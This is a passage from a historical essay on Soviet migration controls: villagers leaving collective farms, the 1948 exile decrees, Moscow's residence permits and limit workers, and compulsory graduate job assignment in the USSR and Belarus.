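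There is less evidence of outright bribery. Obozrevatel's *Why peasants in the USSR were not allowed to have passports* (2024), an article on a Ukrainian news site, wrongly asserts that bribing police officers was the only way round the system, when there were several others. Siegelbaum and Moch mention villagers who found work at a factory gate and then got passports "by informal means", which could mean a bribe, a favour or an employer's help. How often villagers paid bribes is unknown.

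### The ways out

Conscription took young men off the farm whether or not the chairman agreed, and after their discharge they could look for work in a town instead of going home. This route required several years in the army and was closed to most women. Sokolov finds that it had become an important way out of the village by the end of the 1930s. After the war, some veterans also refused to return to badly paid farm work.

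Vocational schools trained teenagers for factories and railways. The state drafted many of the pupils, so some families could see a school as a punishment while others saw it as an opportunity. After training, pupils had to work where the state sent them.

A recruitment contract gave an adult a lawful reason to leave, in exchange for a fixed term at a site the recruiter chose. Sokolov writes that recruits often cared less about the job than about getting away from the farm. Recruiters signed up 773,000 rural workers in 1946 and 667,000 in 1948. Recruiters, vocational schools and enterprises hiring directly took a combined 2.1 million people in 1946 and 1.5 million in 1948.

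A family that sent a child to study lost a worker and often had to support the child for years, but the child could leave the farm for good. A teenager already at school in a town at sixteen, the age for a first passport, probably had a better chance of getting one than an adult member of the farm. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Russian Village* argues that the passport rule, which was meant to keep people in the village, itself led families to send their young people to the cities.

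Marrying someone in a town gave a collective farmer an address and a household to join, but not a passport, so the farmer still had to deal with the farm. The number of people who left this way is unknown.

Seasonal work was the oldest route, and peasants had used it long before the revolution. Workers needed a short-term paper, or none if the employer did not ask. Building sites employed 723,000 people in 1929 and more than 3.1 million in 1932, and most of the migrants among them later stayed on in factories. In one survey, 82 percent of construction workers had come because of what fellow villagers told them. After two or three seasons in the same town, a man knew where to sleep and which foremen asked no questions, and he might eventually stay instead of returning to his village.

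### How many left

Between the 1926 and 1939 censuses, 19 to 23 million villagers became town residents. Estimates differ mainly in how they count about five million people who had not moved but whose villages the government reclassified as towns.

Sokolov's yearly figures show that the passport slowed migration to the towns only briefly. Towns gained 4.1 million migrants in 1931, 2.7 million in 1932 and 0.8 million in 1933, the first year of the passport system. In 1934 and 1935 they gained about 2.5 million a year, close to the average for 1929–32. Ablazhey dates the recovery a year later. The 1933 figure was low partly because the police were expelling people from the towns. UNITED24 Media's *How the Soviet Passports Kept Millions in Slave-Like Conditions* reports that Ukrainian cities lost several hundred thousand residents in the first months of 1933.

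These are net figures, and total movement was much larger. Siegelbaum and Moch report nearly 12 million arrivals in the cities in 1934 and a net gain of two to three million, so about four people left for every five who arrived.

The records for the 1940s are worse. Farm statisticians counted 161,371 members who left in 1946 without doing their required work, but official recruitment that year was thirteen times as large. Lévesque believes that unofficial departures outnumbered both. That may be right, but it can't be checked because no office recorded those departures.

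Collective farmers kept leaving after Stalin, and thousands of villages in central Russia lost their young people. The number of working collective farmers fell from 18.6 million in 1965 to 15.2 million in 1975, according to the official Soviet statistical yearbook for 1975. More than half of that fall came from changes in the number of farms. On the farms that still existed in 1975, the workforce shrank by about a tenth, from 16.8 to 15.2 million, and some of that drop came from retirements and deaths.

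Farmers could leave only with permission, but in many years the state gave it to more than a million people, so we cannot say what share of departures was illegal. The government wanted peasants both on the farms and in the factories, and Lévesque finds that the needs of industry usually prevailed.

### Exile by vote of the village

In 1948 the government tried to frighten the remaining farmers into working. Farms counted their members' work in labour-days, which they paid for in grain or cash after meeting their deliveries to the state. Since 1942 each able-bodied adult had owed 100 to 150 labour-days a year, depending on the region. In 1946, 30 percent of farms paid no cash for labour-days, and nearly three-quarters paid half a kilogram of grain or less for each one. About four million people a year fell short of the minimum. Courts could sentence them to corrective labour on their own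 farm, but in 1947 local authorities failed to enforce 60 percent of these sentences.

Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Ukraine, proposed a harsher penalty in a report to Stalin of 20 January 1948. He had found a tsarist law that let peasant communities send away members who threatened their well-being, and he wanted farm meetings to have the same power over people who avoided work. A decree of 21 February gave them this power in most of Ukraine, and a decree of 2 June extended it to the rest of the Soviet Union apart from the recently annexed western territories. The historian V. P. Popov attributes the idea to Khrushchev's wish to be promoted back to Moscow. Lévesque doubts this, partly because the leadership had already restored Khrushchev's standing by then.

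By March 1953, farm meetings had exiled 33,266 people, usually for eight years, to places such as northern timber camps and the mines of Yakutia. A further 13,598 people chose to go with exiled relatives. More than a third of the exiles came from Ukraine.

Village meetings formally decided whom to exile, but party activists chose the candidates beforehand, or the chairman did where the village had no party cell. The Ukrainian rules required two-thirds of the members to attend and two-thirds of those present to vote openly for exile, and the district authorities then had to confirm the sentence. Police seated the candidates in the front rows and led them out before the vote. In Kazakhstan, 86 percent of members attended these meetings and 4.4 percent spoke.

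Chairmen and district officials used the meetings to get rid of people who had annoyed them. In the Novgorod region, a farmer named Fedorova had organized a complaint that got her chairman removed, and district officials then proposed to exile her. Of the 75 people at the meeting, eight voted for exile and one against, but the minutes recorded 75 for and one against. At a meeting in Sumy province, only a minority supported exiling two men. The officials asked opponents to stand up and speak, and when nobody dared, the officials recorded a unanimous vote.

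Outsiders were also easy to name for exile. In Kazakhstan 17 percent of the exiles were not farm members, and officials in Tajikistan exiled rural teachers. Elsewhere meetings exiled disabled veterans, whom the rules exempted, and people who had done their required work.

The number of exiles also depended on pressure from Moscow. After the Central Committee reprimanded six regions for lack of effort, the number rose from 8 to 101 in Omsk and from none to 78 in Sverdlovsk, but barely changed in Rostov and Kurgan. District authorities sometimes overturned sentences, including 469 of 2,153 in Kursk.

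Some villagers defended their neighbours, and at least one chairman killed himself the night before a meeting, leaving a note that he had not wanted to deport people. Khrushchev told Stalin about a woman near Odessa who, after a vote to exile two people, said to a party official that "those are sly who granted us the right to deport ourselves".

### Why the threat did not work

The table gives Lévesque's figures in thousands. People who did no work for the farm are included among those who fell short.

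| Year | Fell short of the minimum | Did no work for the farm | Expelled from the farm | Exiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 4,331 | 366 | 259 | – |
| 1947 | 3,881 | 309 | 220 | – |
| 1948 | 3,610 | 287 | 241 | 27.3 |
| 1949 | 4,493 | 419 | 239 | 4.8 |
| 1950 | 4,830 | 537 | 155 | 0.7 |
| 1951 | 4,070 | 481 | 166 | 0.2 |
| 1952 | 3,641 | 435 | 162 | 0.3 |

The number of people who fell short of the minimum rose by nearly 900,000 in 1949, though it should have fallen if the exile of some farmers had frightened their neighbours. It rose again in 1950. (Lévesque writes that the number who did no work fell markedly in 1950, but the study's own table shows an increase.) Some of the rise may come from the western territories, where the state was still forming new farms and the June decree did not apply. New work norms in 1948 could also have made the minimum harder to reach, though Lévesque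 doubts that many farms applied them. Neither explanation is evidence that the decrees made people work more. Their one visible success was in getting some of the remaining independent peasants to join collective farms, about a thousand in each of the few regions that reported it.

The threat of exile was small to begin with. Meetings in 1948 exiled fewer than one in a hundred of those who fell short that year, and a farmer could be exiled for quarrelling with the chairman as easily as for not working. Above all, the decrees did not change pay. In 1946 and 1947, a family that put its time into labour-days instead of its own plot risked starving. Police intercepted letters from exiles in Chita and Yakutia who told their relatives not to fear the decree, because they now earned more than they had on the farm. Most exiles had a much harder time, but the letters show that some people thought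 they had little to lose.

Regional leaders stopped organizing meetings once Moscow stopped asking for results. The decree stayed in force until March 1953, but 96 percent of the people exiled under it had been sent away by the end of 1949.

### Why farmers finally got passports

UNITED24 Media reports that the authorities issued about 50 million passports under the 1974 statute between 1976 and 1981. The yearbook lists only 13.5 million collective farm households in 1975, so if all the passports went to collective farmers, each household would have needed nearly four people over sixteen. Either the total includes other villagers or it is too high.

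Decades of departures had shown that withholding passports did not keep people on the farm, and the policy may have made young people leave faster. This gave the government a practical reason to end it, but departures alone do not explain why it ended when it did. When peasants fled in far greater numbers in the early 1930s, the government responded by introducing the passport system, and it responded to the postwar crisis on the farms with exile.

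Most of the population had lived in towns since the early 1960s. By the 1970s farmers also had guaranteed wages and pensions, so the state could keep them by means other than compulsion. Obozrevatel reports that Dmitry Polyansky, a senior member of Brezhnev's government, had also raised the question of peasants' rights.

The government also wanted everyone on the same register. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets told they need new internal passports* reports that a 1981 official notice required all citizens to obtain the new passport by 1 January 1982. They would need it to get a job, enter a university or draw a pension. Once the state required the passport for all these purposes, it could hardly go on refusing it to millions of pensioners and workers.

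The departures therefore probably made the old rule useless, and these other changes made it easy to abandon. The government gave up less than it seemed to, because a farmer still needed the farm's papers to take a city job, and the chairman kept some bargaining power.

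## Getting permission to live in Moscow

Even with a passport, a villager could not simply move to Moscow. Newcomers needed a propiska to get a job and a job to get a propiska. *The Soviet-Russian production of homelessness* (Höjdestrand, 2003) sums this up with a Russian saying: "no propiska, no job – no job, no propiska". The Wilson Quarterly, an American magazine, explained in 1985 that newcomers also needed housing to get a propiska and a propiska to get housing.

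Moscow kept growing despite the limits on moving there. Its population rose from a little over seven million in 1970 to about 8.7 million in 1985, according to *Migrants and Muscovites* (Elliott 2019), a dissertation based on the files of the city's labour office. Some newcomers married residents, used connections or paid bribes, and others lived in the city illegally. Many more came through a legal exception, which the state made because Moscow's factories and building sites were short of workers.

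### Marriage

A resident's husband or wife could register at the resident's address, so marriage was one of the quickest ways into the city. In 1970 the newspaper Izvestiya wrote about a marriage broker named Leonid Kazakevich, a story The Wilson Quarterly later retold. Kazakevich, who came from Baku, got his own Moscow permit by marrying a woman there, which cost him a car. To recover the money, he married three more women in turn so that each could live legally at his address. He then arranged marriages for other people and made thousands of roubles before the authorities caught him.

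Nobody knows how many of these sham marriages there were. Mervyn Matthews, who wrote a history of the passport system, suggested using divorces as a guide. Höjdestrand cites figures from Matthews's book for 1988, when Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev together had 1.7 times as many divorces per head as the country as a whole, and a third fewer births than other towns. These figures are weak evidence, because sham marriages would produce this pattern but so would cramped flats and the ordinary differences between life in a big city and a small one. Some couples also divorced only on paper, to claim more living space.

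Muscovites often accused migrants of marrying for a permit and a flat. According to *Becoming a Muscovite*, a web page that accompanies Elliott's dissertation, some may have done so, but the gains were usually modest. The newcomer often moved into a flat that already housed grandparents, other young couples and their children.

### Relatives, favours and suburbs

Relatives could help too, but the rules on living space limited whom they could register. According to Höjdestrand, who did fieldwork among homeless people in St Petersburg in 1999, a household could add a spouse, a child or an elderly parent. It could add anyone else only if it had room to spare under the living-space norm, which was nine square metres per adult for most of the Soviet period. Many families already had less than that, so they could rarely register a cousin or a friend.

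Relatives in Moscow could give a newcomer somewhere to stay while he looked for work. Mikhail Kalinovsky, whom Elliott interviewed, visited an aunt and uncle there after his army service, found a job and then helped his three brothers to move. Officials also sometimes made exceptions. A man named Bartanov came from Armenia in 1976 to work at the ZIL car factory. He later enrolled at Moscow State University and changed jobs, and ended up with neither a permit nor a place to live. He petitioned the reception office of the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, and received a temporary permit to live with a relative.

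Favours left fewer traces in the archives than petitions. In a footnote to *The Myth of Managed Migration*, Buckley repeats a leading Russian sociologist's account of how professors hired nannies or nurses from villages. A professor needed only one police officer's child in her class. The officer arranged the residence permit, and the child presumably got a passing grade. When the village girl left, usually to marry a man from the city, the professor could easily find another as long as she could offer a permit. This was blat, the exchange of favours through personal connections, and it relied on police officers breaking a rule they were supposed to enforce. The account is based on one sociologist's experience, so it doesn't show how common such arrangements were. Other people paid officials. The Wilson Quarterly remarks that a person might at some point have to "buy" an official, but that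 connections and family ties mattered more.

Living in Moscow without a permit was an offence that could bring a couple of years in prison. People without one also had trouble enrolling in a school, seeing a doctor or collecting a parcel from the post office. But managers who were short of workers often ignored a missing permit, and some housed unregistered people themselves. Elliott found that in one dormitory for young migrants whom enterprises had hired to prepare for the 1980 Olympics, only 43 of the 780 residents had a proper temporary permit.

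Others settled just outside Moscow. A permit for a town in the surrounding region did not allow its holder to live in the city, but he could commute there, so Moscow gained workers who did not count towards its official population. The surrounding towns grew faster than the city, and some of their residents spent three hours or more travelling. The Soviet demographer Viktor Perevedentsev regarded these towns as a useful reserve of labour. His critics replied that long journeys lowered people's quality of life and could make them less productive.

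### How an enterprise got a limit

The legal exception was an enterprise's quota for workers from outside Moscow, called the limit. Bilik (2026), in *Citizenship Under the Plan*, a study of Moscow's workers' dormitories, dates the programme from the early 1960s to 1987. It was supposed to fill a labour shortage that the head of the city's labour office put at nearly 200,000 workers in 1969.

Elliott describes how an enterprise obtained its limit in the 1970s. The State Planning Committee set five-year production targets and estimated how many workers they would need. Ministries divided these numbers among their enterprises, and each enterprise compared its share with its existing staff. The city's labour office then tried to fill the gap with Muscovites who were not working, mainly pensioners, students and mothers at home. In its 1972 campaign, the office put up 11,570 hand-painted signs,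 ran 55 newspaper advertisements and printed more than 20,000 pamphlets for housewives. The enterprise negotiated a limit for the remaining vacancies with the labour committee of the Russian republic. It also had to give each outside worker a bed in a dormitory room for two to four people.

An enterprise with a limit could get a newcomer out of the circle because it supplied the job, the address and the temporary permit together. The state fixed wage rates, so a building firm could not simply raise pay until Muscovites took its jobs, but it could offer people from elsewhere the right to live in Moscow.

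Managers had reasons to ask for more workers than they needed, and the labour office gave priority to twelve large enterprises. Yet in the early 1970s most enterprises did not fill their limits, and usually recruited 85 to 90 percent of the number allowed. Enterprises also got round the rules, for example by housing people without registering them, or by obtaining workers for one purpose and using them for another.

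Because Moscow had to finish its Olympic stadiums by the summer of 1980, the state let building organizations bring in extra people. An inspection in March 1977 found that one of them, Mosstroi, had received 1,240 migrants for Olympic work and had never put 760 of them on an Olympic project. Another, Mospromstroi, had moved 815 of its 1,370 to other sites. By the end of the games, about 24,000 people who had come for Olympic construction had never worked on it. The organizations had ordinary production plans to meet and could not otherwise have got these workers.

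### People who came first and looked for work afterwards

The table shows how many limit workers arrived. The figure for 1974 comes from Bilik and the others from Elliott.

| Year | Limit workers arriving in Moscow |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 62,646 |
| 1976–78 | about 59,000 a year |
| 1980 | about 50,000 |
| 1983 | 46,000, plus a few thousand through state recruiters |
| 1985 (forecast) | 26,400, plus 4,300 through state recruiters |

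Most of these people were under 24, single and ethnically Russian, and came from villages in the regions around Moscow. Elliott finds that about three-quarters of those who came in the early 1970s travelled to Moscow on their own and got jobs directly from factories. State recruiters offered 200 roubles towards the move, a large sum, but only 100 of the 2,500 people who left the nearby Vladimir region for limit jobs in 1972 used a recruiter. Natalia Shvetsova, who gave up plans to become a teacher in Volgograd and moved to a Moscow factory in 1975, told Elliott that "everyone knew there was work in Moscow". The pay was 50 percent higher than in her old job, but she moved for the excitement of the capital.

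In most cases, then, the limit legalized a move that someone had already decided to make. Some people used it for reasons that had little to do with filling a vacancy. Kuftina wanted to be near her twenty-year-old daughter, a limit worker at the AZLK car factory. She first took a job at a brickworks on the other side of the city, then became the caretaker of an AZLK dormitory, a job that also came with a temporary permit. Muscovites did not want such work. According to The Wilson Quarterly, caretakers also acted as agents for the local police, which may be part of the reason.

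The labour office did not like enterprises hiring newcomers directly. It had placed only 6 percent of the 178,000 people to whom enterprises gave temporary permits between 1976 and 1978. In the late 1970s it persuaded the city government to let it vet and assign newcomers itself, but enterprises went on hiring directly. The office soon claimed success, reporting that recorded cases of poor work or broken contracts among out-of-town workers had fallen from 31 in 1977 to almost none in 1978. But 31 is implausibly low for a year in which tens of thousands of people arrived, so the office was probably missing most cases.

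### What held the worker and the employer

By law, a limit worker who left the job for any reason had seven days to leave Moscow. In 1976 the ZIL factory committee dismissed a woman named Ulianova, who had missed many days of work and failed to answer three summonses, and her permit ended at once.

A worker who stayed could eventually get a permanent permit, but accounts differ on how long this took. Bilik gives at least three years and evidence of "positive character", *Becoming a Muscovite* gives four years with one employer, and Höjdestrand gives ten. The accounts probably differ because the city had no single rule. Elliott finds that the city government set no minimum or maximum and only recommended periods, such as three years for office workers. The Moscow metro made its workers wait ten. One of them reached the top of the metro's housing list after eight years but could not move into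 a Moscow flat without a permanent permit, and finally got a flat in Lyubertsy, outside the city. Municipal law did not clearly cover the conditions for a permanent permit, so workers depended heavily on their employer's judgement. In 1974 the machine workers' union asked the authorities to put the conditions into law.

But employers also depended on their workers. In January 1983 a senior police inspector named Smirnov complained to the city's leaders that factory managers kept pleading for limit workers who had broken the law. He said the police gave in and let "apparently indispensable workers" stay. Bilik finds that managers preferred to reform offenders through the dormitory's lectures, residents' councils and volunteer patrols. The state had promoted these institutions to create better socialist citizens, but enterprises used them mostly to get people to work sober and on time. In 1977,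 425 people broke the rules in the dormitories of one large construction enterprise. Residents' councils questioned 371 of them, and 131 limit workers had to leave Moscow.

The permit seems to have kept people in their jobs. The twenty largest enterprises in Moscow's Lyublino district lost 76 percent of the Muscovites they hired between 1971 and 1975, but only 43 percent of the limit workers. Muscovites, unlike limit workers, could change jobs without losing the right to live in the city. The two groups may also have differed in age and in the work they did, so the permit may not explain the whole gap.

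Limit workers were much more likely to leave where conditions were bad. Glavmosstroi, Moscow's largest building enterprise, hired 13,000 of them in 1977, and 40 percent had quit or lost their jobs by the end of the year. A foreman described ten young electricians who left after the enterprise crowded them into cold, badly kept rooms. Site managers at one Glavmosstroi division said in 1970 that limit workers also often lost their jobs when they married, because under the rules married people no longer qualified for a dormitory bed. Bilik concludes that a large share of those who left did so by choice, since recorded expulsions were few by comparison.

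### The ceiling of 7.5 million

In 1971 the government adopted a General Plan for Moscow, which was supposed to keep the population to 7.5 million in 1985. This left room for about 400,000 more people. The city grew by about 1.6 million instead and exceeded the limit by 1.2 million, or 16 percent.

The same plan made the ceiling very hard to keep, because it and the five-year plan adopted that year called for more housing and consumer goods, which required more builders and factory workers. Perevedentsev argued that ministries kept putting new plants in big cities because labour was more productive there and each plant cost less to run. New plants needed more workers, who needed homes, shops and schools, which took still more workers to build and staff.

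By the definitions used here, the missed ceiling was mainly an incentive problem. Better information would not have solved it, because officials negotiated the limits themselves and could add up how many people they were letting in. But an official who refused an enterprise its workers put that year's production target at risk, while the crowding from approving them built up slowly and affected the whole city.

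Limit workers accounted for only part of the growth. Bilik reports that they made up 91 percent of all migrants to Moscow in 1973, but their share must have fallen by 1980. The population rose by 85,000 that year. Births exceeded deaths by about 15,000 a year in this period, so migration must have added about 70,000 people. Only about 50,000 limit workers arrived in 1980, and some soon left, so at least 20,000 of the new residents came some other way. They would have included husbands and wives of Muscovites, and officials and specialists whose employers had sponsored them.

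### The ban of 1986

By the mid-1980s the supply of limit workers was running out because so many young people had already left the villages around Moscow. In late 1985 the city was short of 54,000 workers. Meanwhile, residents and officials blamed migrants for the crowded metro and long housing queues, although many migrants had come to build the housing.

The Moscow Soviet, the city's government, stopped taking in new limit workers from 1 January 1986. It also asked the Academy of Sciences to identify inefficient enterprises that the city could streamline or close. With fewer jobs to fill, the city would need fewer outsiders, and Muscovites could take the remaining jobs.

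Muscovites would not take these heavy and dangerous jobs. *Becoming a Muscovite* reports that they thought of the work as "migrant labor" and that managers and office staff ended up on the assembly lines. The Moscow Soviet then reversed its decision. It could have foreseen the problem, because its labour office had been trying to interest residents in such jobs for fifteen years. In 1980 about 17,000 school leavers in Moscow went straight to work, but only 500 of them went into construction or maintenance, Elliott reports.

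The ban would have hurt construction most, although it is unclear how much. Elliott says in one passage that limit workers made up about 80 percent of Moscow's construction workers, and in another that they made up nearly 40 percent of the workforce in construction and car making. Even the lower figure is far more than the city could have replaced in a few months. It is also uncertain how long the reprieve lasted, because Bilik says the whole programme ended in 1987.

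### Price, lure or exclusion

Historians and social scientists disagree about how the permit affected people who wanted to move. Buckley argues that it acted like a price when people were deciding whether to move, but worked against the market once they had arrived. People without a permit could not join the networks through which the city distributed goods and services. They could get a permit by semi-legal means, live in Moscow without access to those networks, or not move. The village nanny whose employer taught a police officer's child got a permit semi-legally, while the migrants who could not collect their own parcels lived in the city without one.

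Elliott agrees that the permit alone did little to stop migration, but argues that it also attracted people. Enterprises used the temporary permit as a lure, and young villagers accepted hard jobs to get it. The low turnover in Lyublino supports this view, as do the many people who set out for Moscow without a job, expecting to find one that came with a permit. Elliott limits the argument to the period before the late 1970s. From then on, enterprises had trouble providing the flats and other benefits that had made the bargain attractive, and fewer people came.

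These two accounts are compatible. An enterprise could attract workers with the right to live in Moscow only because most people did not have that right. If anyone could have moved there freely, the building firms would have had to find another way to fill their worst jobs.

Höjdestrand describes people who had little chance of getting a permit. Until 1995 anyone sentenced to more than six months in prison lost their propiska. Relatives could register them again after their release, but did not have to. Former prisoners without a willing family risked another sentence for living without a permit or a job, and employers were reluctant to hire them. Of the roughly 140 homeless people in St Petersburg who told Höjdestrand about their past, 42 percent had lost their homes in this way. The hidden homeless of the Soviet period, who usually stayed with someone and concealed their status, also included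 former limit workers whose temporary permits had run out.

The comparison with a price works badly for these people, because anyone with enough money can pay a price, while a former prisoner without relatives had almost nothing that the authorities would accept. Even limit workers depended on their employer for what they could offer in exchange for permission. Elliott describes their temporary permit as probation and denies that it made them second-class citizens, but Bilik points out that their contracts denied them the rights to housing, welfare and permanent employment that long-term residents had. Elliott's description fits those who stayed long enough to become permanent residents, such as Kalinovsky and Shvetsova, who both remembered their dormitories fondly. It fits less well for the 43 percent in Lyublino who left their jobs, since three-quarters of them also left Moscow.

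The permit's effect on Moscow's growth is harder to establish. Medium-sized cities without the same restrictions grew slightly faster than Moscow and Leningrad, which could mean that the rules diverted some people, but Buckley considers the difference so small that it could be an error in the statistics. Perevedentsev challenged an official of the State Planning Committee to lift the restrictions in a single city and see what happened to its labour supply, but the official refused to consider it.

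## Graduates sent to compulsory posts, in the USSR and in Belarus today

Villagers who went to Moscow for a temporary permit could choose which factory to ask, but students finishing a full-time course at a Soviet university or technical college had less say. A commission offered each of them a first post, and those who accepted had to work there for three years. In return, graduates did not have to look for a job. Belarus dropped this system when the Soviet Union broke up, restored it in 1997 and still uses it for tens of thousands of graduates a year.

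The plan fixed how many engineers or teachers each employer would receive, but it contained very little to help decide which engineer should go to which factory. The students' teachers and factory staff often decided this between themselves beforehand.

### From the plan to the post

According to Grossman, under a decree of March 1968 the republics drew up a distribution plan, which the planners in Moscow coordinated and approved. Each college then got its own list of enterprises, showing how many graduates each was due to receive in each speciality.

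A commission at the college matched graduating students to posts. The director chaired it, and his deputy came from the ministry that took most of the college's graduates. The Communist Party and its youth league also had members on it. Deans and local employers could attend if the commission let them. The commission had to finish at least four months before graduation.

Horie (2012), in *Recruiting new graduates in Russia*, summarizes the rules for the interview. The commission reviewed the student's speciality, grades, health, family circumstances, research, and political or voluntary work, and heard what the student wanted. The chairman then made an offer in the student's presence, naming the employer, job, pay and housing.

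The state enforced the three years mainly through the next employer. A manager could not lawfully hire anyone who had graduated within the past three years unless the graduate had papers assigning them to that enterprise or allowing them to find their own job. Refusing a post could have worse consequences, including criminal prosecution, according to Petrova and Sitnikova (2025) in *Nostalgia, Self-Determination, and Freedom of Choice*. Until 1956, a graduate who quit without permission also broke the June 1940 decree, as any other employee would.

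The first employer also could not dismiss a graduate without permission from a higher authority, such as the ministry. Grossman thinks this rule preserved bad matches, because it ruled out even a transfer within the same plant. In July 1972 the government therefore introduced a probationary year, during which the employer could find out what the graduate was good at. A 1987 report in Horie's study describes what seems to have been a probation of this kind at Izomer, an enterprise in Novosibirsk. New engineers had an individual work plan and 40 to 45 hours of training over the winter, and a committee of nine under the chief engineer judged the results. One engineer failed in 1986 and lost the job.

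The decree allowed the commission to let graduates find their own work only if the plan held no suitable post for them and they were disabled, pregnant, or married to a military officer or to another graduate serving the three years. In 1975 about 15 percent of those subject to assignment, nearly 180,000 people, got this permission. Many of them may have qualified under the rules, but an exception this large also gave commissions something to grant as a favour.

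### What the commission knew

Horie obtained papers from a teacher who had trained semiconductor engineers at a technical university in Novosibirsk since Soviet times. The papers include the list of posts for the class of June 1984, on which the teacher changed some of the numbers by hand.

| Employer | Place | Posts on the list | After the teacher's changes | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz | Novosibirsk | 14 | 11 | None |
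| Vostok | Novosibirsk | 7 | 10 | None |
| Izomer | Novosibirsk | 7 | 10 | None |
| Four others | Novosibirsk | 7 | 7 | None at three; a contact's name at the fourth |
| Two employers | Towns near Novosibirsk | 3 | 3 | Dormitory at one |
| Two employers | Omsk | 3 | 3 | Dormitory |
| Engineering plant | Miass, in the Urals | 3 | 3 | Dormitory |
| Chemical plant | Rezh, in the Urals | 1 | 1 | Dormitory |
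| Academy of Sciences | Not given | 2 | 2 | Not given |

Every post that had a job title was listed as "engineer", and most of these paid the standard rate. Anyone using the list could see which town a graduate would live in and whether there was a bed, but not what the engineer would design or repair, who would be in charge, or whether the work was worth doing.

The university's list of students gave just as little information. It recorded each student's average grade, home town and marital status, and whether they had children. This was enough to keep a parent near a family flat, or to avoid sending someone with nowhere to live to a factory without housing, but not to tell a good designer from a good production engineer.

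### Matches made before the commission met

The people who did know these things had met during internships. Students in this speciality worked at enterprises in their first, third, fourth and fifth years, first observing, then working in production, then in design, and finally on a diploma project. About two months before each internship, a teacher visited the enterprise to agree on the programme with the students' supervisors there. By graduation the students had seen several workplaces, and the teacher knew which managers wanted which students.

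This teacher and his colleagues ran their internships at Soyuz, Vostok and Izomer, enterprises that together had most of the places. His changes gave Vostok and Izomer three more graduates each and Soyuz three fewer. Formally, the ministries set the numbers, and a teacher had no power over them. Horie concludes that the teacher could negotiate because he knew the enterprises so well. It may also have helped that all three belonged to the same ministry.

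A second list, from an undisclosed year late in the Soviet period, shows how the teacher placed students. He went down the class in order of grades, pencilled in an employer for each student and then talked to them. Horie prints the top 36 of 43 names. The teacher marked 32 of these 36 as having accepted his proposal, and the other four ended up at Izomer. About 25 of the 36 went to one of the three internship enterprises.

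Soyuz was probably the least popular of the three. It had the most posts on the 1984 list, but none of the top 23 students went there, while seven of the next thirteen did. Its unpopularity would also explain why the teacher had moved places away from it. Two students from the Far East went to Izomer with "Khabarovsk" written beside the name, presumably to work nearer home. The teacher reassigned the seventh-ranked student, a married parent from Rostov, from the chemical plant in Rezh to Izomer.

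Informal bargaining in this case supplied information missing from the plan. The Novosibirsk teacher mostly filled the places he had been given, with people who had already tried the work, whereas the Moscow managers who hid runaway fitters in 1944 took workers from another plant. The evidence is limited because the papers and memories come from one teacher, who had reason to think he had done the job well, and the printed list leaves out the seven students with the lowest grades, who had the least choice. Horie writes that such students could end up in remote areas or in the army.

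### Who lacked such contacts

Coming from another city does not seem to have been a handicap in this class. Nine of the 36 students came from outside Novosibirsk, and eight of them got places at the internship enterprises. The arrangement depended on the kind of college. Regional technical colleges existed largely to supply local factories and had worked with them for years. History and linguistics students had no factories to intern at, and Petrova and Sitnikova note that humanities graduates found it harder to get work than engineers did.

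Grossman writes that a graduate with "little promise or pull" had to accept a job in a low-priority industry in a place with few amenities. Promise meant grades, which any student could try to earn, while pull depended on whom one's parents or teachers knew.

Rita Vilkobrisskaya, a Jewish student who graduated in Lvov in 1955, needed such help twice, as she recounts in Centropa's *Rita Vilkobrisskaya Biography*, an interview in an archive of Jewish family histories. She went second before the commission, when various posts were still open, but it offered her Syktyvkar and Yakutsk, in the far north. She could not go because she had had tuberculosis. She telephoned her mother, who came to the institute and arranged for Rita to look for work herself.

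Then employers saw "Item 5" in her passport, the line that gave her nationality as Jewish, and turned her down. The ministry in Kiev promised her a post but did nothing. Finally a lecturer at the institute spoke to an acquaintance on the state printing committee, who got her an assignment as an economist at a printing house in Lutsk.

She blames the employers' refusals on her nationality. She does not say why the commission offered her only the north. If it called students in order of grades, as happened in Novosibirsk, she would normally have had a better choice, since she was called second. Her interview shows that a Jewish graduate could lose by escaping assignment, because an assigned employer had to take her and others could refuse. A single interview cannot establish how often commissions or employers discriminated against Jews.

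### Ways to avoid a post

Marriage was the best-known way both to get a Moscow permit and to avoid a distant posting. Petrova and Sitnikova give it as their example of how Soviet students escaped compulsory assignment. Under the 1968 decree, it worked best if the spouse was an officer or was already serving three years somewhere else. A 51-year-old head of a theatre's costume department told the researchers that when two students married each other before graduating, one usually had to give up a preferred post and follow the other.

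A medical reason could also work if officials accepted it. Vilkobrisskaya was really ill and could easily have documented it, but the commission changed its mind only after her mother arrived.

Further study only postponed the obligation. People who finished full-time graduate school also had to work three years in an assigned post, and from 1969 the State Committee for Science and Technology supervised their placement. Military service counted towards the three years, but graduates still had to serve the probationary year after discharge.

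Students could avoid assignment by taking evening or correspondence courses, and the share of graduates who had taken them more than doubled between 1955 and 1975. Most probably studied part-time because they already had jobs, so this was not large-scale evasion, but it did shrink the group that the state could assign.

### How many stayed away or worked in another field

Reliable national figures for Soviet graduates who never arrived, or who left early, are hard to find. The state had reasons to collect them, but managers who hired these graduates were breaking the law, which gave employers a motive to obscure the figures. Petrova and Sitnikova write that reluctant graduates did their duties only formally and changed jobs as soon as they could, which added to turnover, but they do not estimate by how much.

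The number of graduates who worked outside their training is also uncertain. Horie reports that by the late Soviet period there were too many engineers, and some had to take posts unrelated to their speciality. A count of mismatches would depend on job titles, so it would miss a semiconductor engineer who spent three years filling in forms at an electronics plant.

Recent Russian data give a rough idea of how graduates fare without compulsory assignment. Petrova and Sitnikova cite the state statistics agency's finding that 72 percent of employed people who had graduated in 2019–21 had jobs that matched their degrees. Without a comparable Soviet figure, we cannot tell which system matched people better.

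### How Belarus brought assignment back

President Lukashenka restored assignment in 1997 to fill jobs graduates did not want, especially medical and teaching posts in areas contaminated by the Chernobyl disaster. Students responded much as Soviet students had. Times Higher Education's *The lure of marrying a man from Minsk* (2000) quotes a third-year student, Nadia Gurina, as saying that marrying a Minsk resident was a popular way to stay in the capital. Another student, Lena Kadushkina, was thinking of giving up her diploma if she found a good enough job in a private company, because with it she might have to spend two years teaching in her small home town.

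Gurina also said that about 70 percent of those who studied in Minsk had managed to stay there the year before. This was a student's estimate and presumably included people who came from Minsk or had lawful posts there, so it does not measure evasion.

The Belarusian government made it more expensive for graduates to leave their posts. A later Times Higher Education report describes a rule that graduates who did not turn up, or who quit within two years, had to refund the cost of their education. The Soviet state had also forbidden employers to hire such graduates, but in Belarus employers who did so without official permission now owed a definite sum.

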